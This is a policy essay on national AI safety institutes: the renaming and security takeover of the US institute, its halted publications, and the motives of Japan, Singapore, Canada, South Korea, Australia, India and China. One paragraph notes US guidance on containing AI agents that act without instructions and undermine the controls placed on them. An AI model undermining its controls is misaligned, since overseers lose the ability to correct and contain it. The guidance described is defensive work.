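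Kyle's assurance that the work "won't change" has held up well, except on bias and free speech. Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair, the government maintained AISI's funding, and AISI went on to build harder tests and publish alarming results about American models.

The same announcement included an agreement between the government and Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services and speed up scientific research. The government's new Sovereign AI unit had negotiated it. The agreement has little to do with severe risk and fits the industrial-policy reading much better. It also made the government a partner of a company whose models its own institute tests, which gave ministers a reason to prefer favourable results.

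AISI's results for Mythos Preview give little sign that they got them. The agreement let the testers speak publicly but, as the release of Mythos 5.1 showed, did not guarantee them access to a model.

### Lutnick's new institute

Five days before the American announcement, officials still planned to keep "safety" in the name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on 29 May that, according to one source who had seen an early draft of the press release, the institute would have largely the same responsibilities as before. On 3 June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick on Transforming the U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2025) announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials therefore seem to have settled many of the institute's tasks before its name and, if so, the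 removal of "safety" reveals little about those tasks.

Lutnick explained the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. He said innovators would no longer be limited by such standards, but he also wanted CAISI to make sure that AI systems met "our national security standards". He was objecting to his predecessors' use of national security as a justification while using it himself.

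The institute, now on its third name, is part of the standards agency NIST. Its current mandate is on NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Some of the work would suit any safety institute, such as making voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The staff also compare American systems with those of rivals and look for hidden back doors in foreign ones.

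Another of its tasks in Lutnick's 2025 announcement is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". AISI has no comparable duty. The task is awkward for a tester. A foreign ministry considering a law on frontier models would want to know what American tests had found, but the people who ran those tests are now instructed to argue against burdensome laws, so the ministry could reasonably wonder whether they would volunteer a result that supported the law.

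This is good evidence for the geopolitical and industrial-policy readings. It is weaker evidence that Lutnick had abandoned safety, since the tests for weapons and cyberattacks stayed in the mandate. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie's statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. The group had a reason to stress continuity because it wanted American testing to survive. But a year later, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, in Tom's Hardware, also described the core function as largely unchanged.

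The American institute had lost its legal backing before Lutnick removed "safety" from its name, and that loss was more important than the renaming. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that required developers to share safety results with the government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. After that, the institute's access depended on agreements that companies were free to refuse.

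In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House made CAISI part of an "AI evaluations ecosystem" and gave it the added job of leading national security assessments of models. The White House also told regulators to explore using such evaluations when they apply existing law, according to Tom's Hardware. The administration was looking for new uses for the tests, which suggests it did not want them to fade away.

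By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with all five leading American developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated those they had made under Biden. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

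That is more access than the institute had under its old name, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. The figure of 40 covers all evaluations "to date", so it does not show how many came after the renaming or how thorough they were. Even so, the institute had not become mainly a trade-promotion office.

### The network and the consortium

In December 2025, the members of the international network of institutes also replaced "safety" in its name with "Measurement, Evaluation and Science". The old name was no longer accurate, since neither the British nor the American member still called itself a safety institute. The new name describes the network's methods but not their purpose. A government can support measurement because it fears the models, wants to sell them, or wants to know how far China lags behind.

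The members kept working on the same problem. They published a list of good practices and open questions in measurement, which NIST announced. Their joint guidance also covers elicitation, which matters most when testers are looking for dangerous abilities.

NIST also renamed its AI Safety Consortium, which about 280 companies, universities and other organisations had joined to advise on measurement. In May 2026 it became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, with six task groups, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. One group works on chemical and biological security and another on bias and the limits of generative tools, so the American consortium kept some work on bias, which Britain had removed from AISI's work. FedScoop also found it unclear what the consortium had been doing since 2024, because NIST had not published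 records of its meetings or results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the work changed with the name.

### Security officials take control

In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, became director of the American institute and lost the job after four days. He had moved across the country and given up equity in Anthropic to take it. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration after refusing to loosen limits on the use of its models in autonomous weapons.

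Ian Hogarth had also given up a stake in Anthropic to lead Britain's institute, and he has kept his post under three prime ministers. Burns had dealt with his conflict of interest in much the same way, so the conflict cannot easily explain why he lasted four days. His removal looks more like the result of a quarrel with a company than a judgement about testing, but it meant that people with his experience would hesitate to apply.

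Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced the same month, had meanwhile made models that can hack into computer networks a serious concern in the White House. Trump responded with Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A month earlier the press had reported that he was considering a compulsory review of new models. The order is voluntary and rules out any licence or official permission for releasing a model. It works as follows:

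1. Security agencies and the Treasury create a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, for a model's cyber abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects secret government systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer that takes part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
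4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

NIST's director is only consulted, and the order does not mention CAISI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that research centres with government contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, and that NIST publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, since there are none at present. Without them, AISI might not get a model even after the American review is over, only because nobody has chosen it as a partner.

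About a week after Trump signed the order, his officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. They had already told it to take down the announcement of its new agreements. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, among the officials behind the halt. CAISI continued to test models privately.

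The halt was not complete, since NIST (2026) released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July. One would expect an exception for a Chinese model from an institute that serves national advantage. A more innocent explanation is that anyone can download GLM-5.2, so CAISI had no developer's secrets to protect and revealed little that a determined attacker could not find out alone.

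Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns, resigned after three months, and the administration did not publicly explain why. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, the White House had just left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that they still had not published it.

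In October, the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. On 8 November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cited two former officials who said that the White House had asked staff to report to one of its offices informally. The institute still had no permanent director, and members of Congress had been asking since August why it had stopped publishing.

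This informal arrangement is harder to check than a formal transfer because no document sets out who may change a finding. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute results to suit the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the institute more prominence and money. Both could happen, since an official close to the president may get a larger budget but have less freedom to report bad news.

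More money would help the institute, which gets about $10 million a year. If each specialist costs $300,000 in pay and overheads, an invented but plausible figure, that would pay for 33 people and leave nothing for computing. Britain's AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Trump's order did not promise new money, since agencies have to carry it out with money Congress has already given them.

Cairncross, who had helped stop the publications, left his post in November. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, took over his duties until the Senate could consider a permanent successor, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. Clayton already led Trump's new task force on AI.

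The table shows how little of this coincided with the loss of the word "safety".

| | Before June 2025 | June 2025 to May 2026 | From June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Safety of advanced AI | Weapons and cyber risks, comparisons with rivals, resistance to foreign regulation | Same on paper, but the NSA director decides which models count as "covered" |
| Leadership | Commerce Department, through NIST | Burns for four days, then Fall | Acting director from July; staff report informally to the White House |
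| Testing | Agreements with two developers | Agreements with five; over 40 evaluations to date by May 2026 | Continues, mostly in private |
| Publication | Draft guidelines and joint tests with Britain | Guidelines and assessments of Chinese models | Halt on assessments in June, with at least one exception; some guidance |

The institute's third name, CAISSI, is even weaker evidence of a change in purpose. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) explains that the new term covers the same technologies as the old one, not only systems far more capable than people. The tasks on the institute's web page use "SI" in place of "AI" but otherwise closely match those in the 2025 announcement, as copied by the innovation-policy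 group SSTI.

### What "national security" covers

The Congressional Research Service describes the American change as a shift from AI safety to AI security. Its example of safety is building human values into a model, and its example of security is protecting AI from cyberattacks. The institutes use "security" more broadly. They mostly want to protect people from attackers who use AI, and governments at Bletchley identified this kind of misuse as one of two safety dangers.

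Officials use "national security" for at least three aims:

- stopping criminals, terrorists or hostile states from using a model to cause severe harm
- stopping a rival from stealing or copying the model
- using the model to gain an advantage over a rival

Only the first of these aims concerns frontier risk as the Bletchley governments described it, but a single test can serve all three. Suppose that during a test, a model finds a flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. A government that wants to prevent harm will quickly tell the software's maker, so that every hospital can install a fix. One that wants an advantage may keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on foreign networks. The NSA has reason to do either, because it defends American systems and also collects foreign intelligence.

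Trump's order contains evidence of both aims. It set up a clearing house to find software vulnerabilities and distribute fixes, which would make little sense unless someone feared an attack. But it also promises to strengthen "our global AI dominance". Its benchmark covers only cyber abilities, which a spy agency can use most readily, and leaves biological weapons to others. That focus may simply reflect alarm about Mythos Preview's hacking abilities.

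Secrecy is ambiguous too. Testers have good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, and criminals can learn which model to try even from a report that it is unusually good at breaking into networks. But a halt on every assessment goes much further than this requires, because testers can publish a model's overall results without the method of attack, as AISI did for Mythos Preview. Danger to the public also doesn't explain why the framework itself had to stay hidden.

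Work on loss of control separates the motives better, because there may be no enemy involved. In the autumn of 2026 the American institute, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency published guidance on what developers should do when AI agents act without instructions and undermine the controls on them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps such as watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work. NIST's consortium, which had six task groups in May, now had a Task Group 8 on monitoring and containing agents, and its members commented on the guidance. This work makes American laboratories safer but does little to put them ahead of Chinese ones.

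So concern about severe harm has also continued in the United States after the removal of the word "safety", and it explains fairly well why the testing goes on. It explains much less about who sees the results, for which national advantage and officials' wish to control a sensitive subject are better explanations. Some of the officials who objected to the halt thought Trump's order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In Allison's terms, this was bargaining between departments, and Cairncross may have wanted control of the testing regardless of what he thought it was for.

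OpenAI asked the administration to preserve CAISI and give it more resources. A critic could take this as a sign that the institute constrained OpenAI very little, since CAISI had never had the power to slow a model's release, whereas security officials might do so if they judged a model too risky. But OpenAI would also have wanted competent testers if it was worried about its own models, and it praised the quality of CAISI's work.

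Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a matter of national security pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Britain did something similar when it removed bias from AISI's work. Unlike the American institute, though, AISI still publishes enough for outsiders to judge how well it does its remaining work.

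## Why other countries set up institutes

Britain and the United States are home to frontier AI developers, while most of the countries that set up institutes after them have few or none. *AISIへの期待* (Saito, 2026), a presentation from Japan's Cabinet Office, puts private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and less than $8 billion in Japan, South Korea, Canada, India and Australia combined.

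They may still need testers. According to *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, governments have to understand what models can do in order to manage the risks and gain the benefits. This is also true of a country that imports its models, since an attacker can use an American model against a Japanese hospital. But the need to understand AI doesn't explain why governments with such different problems chose the same kind of body, often with the same name, within about two years.

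### Pressure, imitation and professional norms

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations are so similar. They argued that once organisations form a recognisable field, the people who run them make them more alike even as they try to change them, and they described three ways this happens.

Coercive similarity occurs when organisations become alike under pressure, especially from those they depend on. A government that set up an institute for this reason would do so soon after a stronger partner asked, and would do little that the partner could not see.

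Mimetic similarity arises when officials who do not know what a technology will do, or what they want to achieve, copy somebody who seems to know. If this explains the other institutes, officials would justify their own by pointing to the British one, and adopt its functions before anyone could tell whether it worked.

Normative similarity comes from shared professional norms. Experts who have the same training and attend the same conferences tend to recommend the same solution to whichever government they advise. Evidence of this would be finding the same people, tools and vocabulary in countries that have little else in common.

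Governments can also reach the same design independently because they face the same danger. But each would then design its institute for the risks in its own country and spend roughly in proportion to the damage it expected.

The summits put some gentle pressure on these governments, though there is little public evidence that any of them was pressured outright. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) report that in Seoul more than twenty countries affirmed the role of AI safety institutes in international cooperation on risk. Once institutes began meeting one another, a government without one had nobody obvious to send. CFG, whose researchers interviewed staff at several institutes, thought that competition also mattered, because each country wanted to shape international rules to fit its own vision.

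Countries did not strictly need an institute to join the international network of institutes. Australia was a founding member in November 2024 but announced its own institute only in 2025. That order is hard to explain by urgent concern about AI models.

### Japan

The Japanese government gives two accounts of its institute's origins. AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026) traces the institute to the Hiroshima AI Process, the talks on rules for generative AI that Japan began after hosting the Group of Seven in May 2023. A comparison from Japan's Cabinet Office starts with the Bletchley summit, which prompted Britain and the United States to found their institutes, and then adds that Japan founded one too. The Hiroshima talks explain Japan's interest in AI rules better than they explain why it chose this kind of body three months after Bletchley.

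Japan created a new institute but put its secretariat inside an existing agency, the Information-technology Promotion Agency. Japan's Cabinet Office describes the institute as a public third party that checks the safety and reliability of AI from a neutral position. The institute had 31 staff, some of whom also held posts elsewhere, and 380 million yen (£1.9 million at the Cabinet Office's exchange rate) from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. The Cabinet Office put the staff of Britain's AISI at about 200, including 90 specialists.

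Japanese officials have emphasised this gap. In its January 2026 plan, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進*, the industry ministry, METI, pointed out that the British institute builds its own evaluation tools and that the Americans were strengthening their ability to analyse risky models. It admitted that Japan's institute had too few people and too little money to do its job properly. The Cabinet Office wanted a stronger institute so that Japan could lead in making international rules. These officials seem to have been motivated more by a wish to match other countries and gain influence than by the discovery of a danger, though the ministry also cited the rapid spread of AI agents and of AI that controls machines.

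The institute has mostly produced practical guidance. According to AISI Japan's *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*, a summary of its work in fiscal 2025, it extended its guide to what evaluators should examine and its guide to red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It also released an open-source tool, with test data, for these evaluations. It leads the work on joint testing in the international network.

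The government also has economic hopes for the institute. Saito's presentation on what the Cabinet Office expected of it began with Japan's low use of generative AI, which 27% of people had used, compared with 70% in the United States and 81% in China. Anthropic signed a memorandum with the institute on sharing evaluation methods and developing tests when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, in October 2025. According to a Cabinet Office record, Takaichi thanked him for cooperating on safety, then said she hoped for more investment, such as a development centre in Japan.

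Concern about frontier risk became more visible on 14 July 2026, when Japan's Cabinet revised its national AI plan only months after adopting it. The Cabinet called for a substantial expansion of the institute because of the growing danger of cyberattacks. *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*, a Jiji Press report in The Nation, links the early revision to rapid advances such as Claude Mythos. Japan also wants early access to new models so it can prepare before they spread, according to CoinGeek's *Japan bolsters AI defenses in wake of cyberattacks*, which relays the Japan Times.

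The industry ministry asked for a stronger institute three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so that model cannot be the whole reason Japan wanted a stronger one. It may have helped turn the ministry's request into Cabinet policy. If so, Japan set up its institute in 2024 largely because other countries had one, and had found a use for it by 2026.

### Singapore, Canada, South Korea and Australia

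In May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, Singapore designated its existing Digital Trust Centre as its AI safety institute, with no identifiable new spending. It had founded the centre in 2022 with a S$50 million grant, and CFG could not establish how much of the grant was left. A government that only wanted to be included in international discussions of AI safety would do the same.

A government that already employed the right specialists and saw no sense in founding a second body would also designate an existing one, and Singapore is arguably such a government. CFG traces Singapore's approach to a 2019 AI governance model, four years before Bletchley, and found that by September 2024 it had already red-teamed a frontier model, when the EU's AI Office had not yet appointed a head for its safety unit. Singapore's centre also works on identifying AI-generated content, and it has to balance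 safety against innovation and the adoption of AI. Singapore probably copied the new title from Britain, but not the work. Designating an existing body is therefore weak evidence of commitment, because it is as easy for an indifferent government as for a serious one.

Canada gave its institute C$50 million in new money over five years. Araujo and colleagues take the figure from an April 2024 speech by the deputy prime minister on "securing Canada's AI advantage", a phrase that emphasises competitiveness rather than preventing catastrophe. OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus* (2024) lists the institute's purposes as supporting Canadian leadership in AI, managing risks and taking part in global policy. The institute has since contributed advice on how much testers should publish. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, lives in Canada, so professional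 norms may have had more influence there than in countries without a scientist of his standing.

Among these countries, South Korea has the least clear reasons for setting up an institute. It co-hosted the summit at which governments endorsed the institutes, and it could hardly recommend them to others without having one itself. It signed the statement that led to the network before it had announced much about its own plans, and CFG left it out of its September 2024 comparison for that reason, along with Canada and Australia. It hosted the network's meeting in July 2026, which shows continued interest, but in cooperation as much as in testing.

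Australia's institute began work in early 2026 with A$29.9 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Australian AI Safety Institute*. It combines research, engineering and policy, and serves as a technical hub for existing regulators. An Australian MP soon asked for up to A$100 million a year. QOSHE's *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026) argues that a modest sum could make Australia a leader in a fast-growing industry while managing risks. Britain made the same case for selling AI assurance, but tests for catastrophic risks are no easier to sell in Australia than in Britain.

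The table sets the announced sums beside Britain's. The sterling figures are rough conversions, and the sums do not all cover the same things.

| Country | Form of the body | Announced money | Rough value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | New institute in a ministry | About £66 million a year | £66 million |
| Canada | New programme spread over existing bodies | C$50 million over five years | £5.5 million |
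| Japan | New institute inside an existing agency | ¥380 million in one supplementary budget | £1.9 million |
| India | Network of existing organisations | ₹204.6 million over five years for all safety projects | £0.4 million |
| Australia | New institute | A$29.9 million in total | Depends on the period it covers |
| Singapore | Existing research centre | S$50 million in 2022, before its designation | No separate sum for the institute |

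### India's fifth of one per cent

India's parliamentary record allows a more exact test. *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025), a written answer from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, on 7 February, breaks down the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year national programme. "Safe & Trusted AI" receives ₹20.46 crore out of ₹10,371.92 crore, or 0.2% of the total (a crore is ten million). Computing power gets 223 times as much, and even overheads and contingencies get five times as much.

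The answer does not mention the institute, which the government had announced only eight days earlier, but the question was about sovereign AI, not safety. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute* reports that the institute may draw its first budget from this same allocation, perhaps with more from other parts of the programme later. It would then have to share the money with eight projects the ministry had already chosen, on topics such as bias in health care, privacy, and making a model forget part of its training data. None of the project titles mentions weapons or loss of human control.

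The Indian government's original allocation set out what it thought each part of the programme was worth, and slow spending across the whole programme cannot explain that allocation. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) gives actual spending in 2024–25 as ₹19.24 crore, less than the safety projects alone are due over five years, and the government cut its estimate for the following year from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore. The projects also suggest what Indian officials understand by safety. A country that plans to use AI in its hospitals has good reason to worry about biased diagnoses, and work on that problem can be sincere even if it has nothing to do with frontier risk.

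The timing of India's institute fits a diplomatic motive. India announced it in January 2025, shortly before co-chairing the Paris summit, and hosted its own summit a year later. If Indian ministers had been afraid of the most capable models, they would probably have given safety more than a fifth of one per cent of the IndiaAI Mission's budget.

### China's association

Unlike the other countries in this group, China has leading AI developers of its own, but its counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, does not test their models. The association debuted publicly at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. It is separate from the Chinese AI Safety Network of 2024.

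The fullest account of the association is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. It found that the association's main function was to represent China in international discussions. The association appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and its website was only in English.

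The people behind it were mostly well-connected academics. They included Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council; and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, announced the association publicly, though its website did not list her. Several had warned of catastrophe for years, including to audiences in China. At a conference in Shanghai in 2024, Yao said that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated".

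The British and American institutes gave these experts something specific to ask for. In July 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, publicly urged China to found an institute so that it could join the growing network. The same month, the Communist Party's leadership adopted the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then put themselves forward to be the institute, and websites appeared claiming to represent one.

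Singer and colleagues think this competition explains why China ended up with a network. It included Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the industry ministry, among others, so the government did not have to choose a winner or commit to regulating its developers. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* is less charitable. It describes a loose network without a secretariat, which may show only that Chinese institutions lacked unified leadership on safety and that the government had not made up its mind. The two accounts are compatible, since an undecided government would also have liked an arrangement that kept its options open.

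DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted the association as a bid to be included in international discussions, since China had been left out when the network began. Singer and colleagues find that both this motive and concern about risk played a part. They judge that the experts were genuinely worried, and a document from the launch calls for warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks". The government's support, they think, came mainly from its wish to take part in global discussions. This resembles Yandle's alliance of "Baptists and bootleggers", in which moral advocates and self-interested groups support the same policy, though here the experts who were worried about risk did most of the organising. The association's name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese, which suits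 both audiences.

Its later record at home is mixed. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that Chinese companies restated an earlier set of safety commitments under the association's name in 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, was not among them. None of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. But Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the Chinese institutions that evaluate models, published its own tests for frontier risks.

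China is the clearest case of a country adopting a similar institute because its experts shared professional norms with experts abroad. Chinese experts had signed the same statements and sat on the same panels as their Western colleagues, and they brought the idea of an institute home to a government whose priority was growth. The institute has not yet gained China membership in the network.

### What small budgets can show

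Setting up an institute with little money is more consistent with imitating other countries, or wanting a place in international discussions, than with urgent concern. But a small state may be wise to leave the expensive work to others, since most of what a tester learns about a model is equally true everywhere.

Suppose ten governments each want to know whether a new model could help someone make a dangerous virus, and a good test costs £1 million (an invented figure). Ten separate tests would cost £10 million, and nine would mostly repeat the first. If the governments split the cost of one test, each would pay £100,000. Each would still need a few people who can understand the result and explain it to ministers, and an institute of 30 might be about the right size for that.

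A government can also pay nothing and read the published results, so we would expect a low budget whether it shares costs fairly, leaves others to pay, or does not care. What it contributes should differ in each case. A government that is sharing the work would supply something its partners lack, such as tests in its own language, and would want firm assurances that they will keep sharing their findings. Japan's leadership of the joint testing and Singapore's early red-teaming look like contributions of this kind. India's fairness projects may be useful, but another government could not learn from them whether a model is dangerous in the sense meant at Bletchley.

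Relying on others also proved riskier than it had seemed in 2024. When the White House interrupted AISI's access to new models in September 2026, any government that depended on British findings risked losing them too. Japan had decided two months earlier to seek its own early access.

A dozen institutes therefore shouldn't be counted as a dozen separate judgements that frontier AI is dangerous. If Japan founded its institute because Britain had one, the Japanese institute adds little evidence beyond the British one. A government's later decisions are more informative, because by then it already belongs to the network and doesn't need to spend anything to join. Japan's Cabinet has now said it wants a much larger institute, and the next few budgets will show how much it is prepared to pay.
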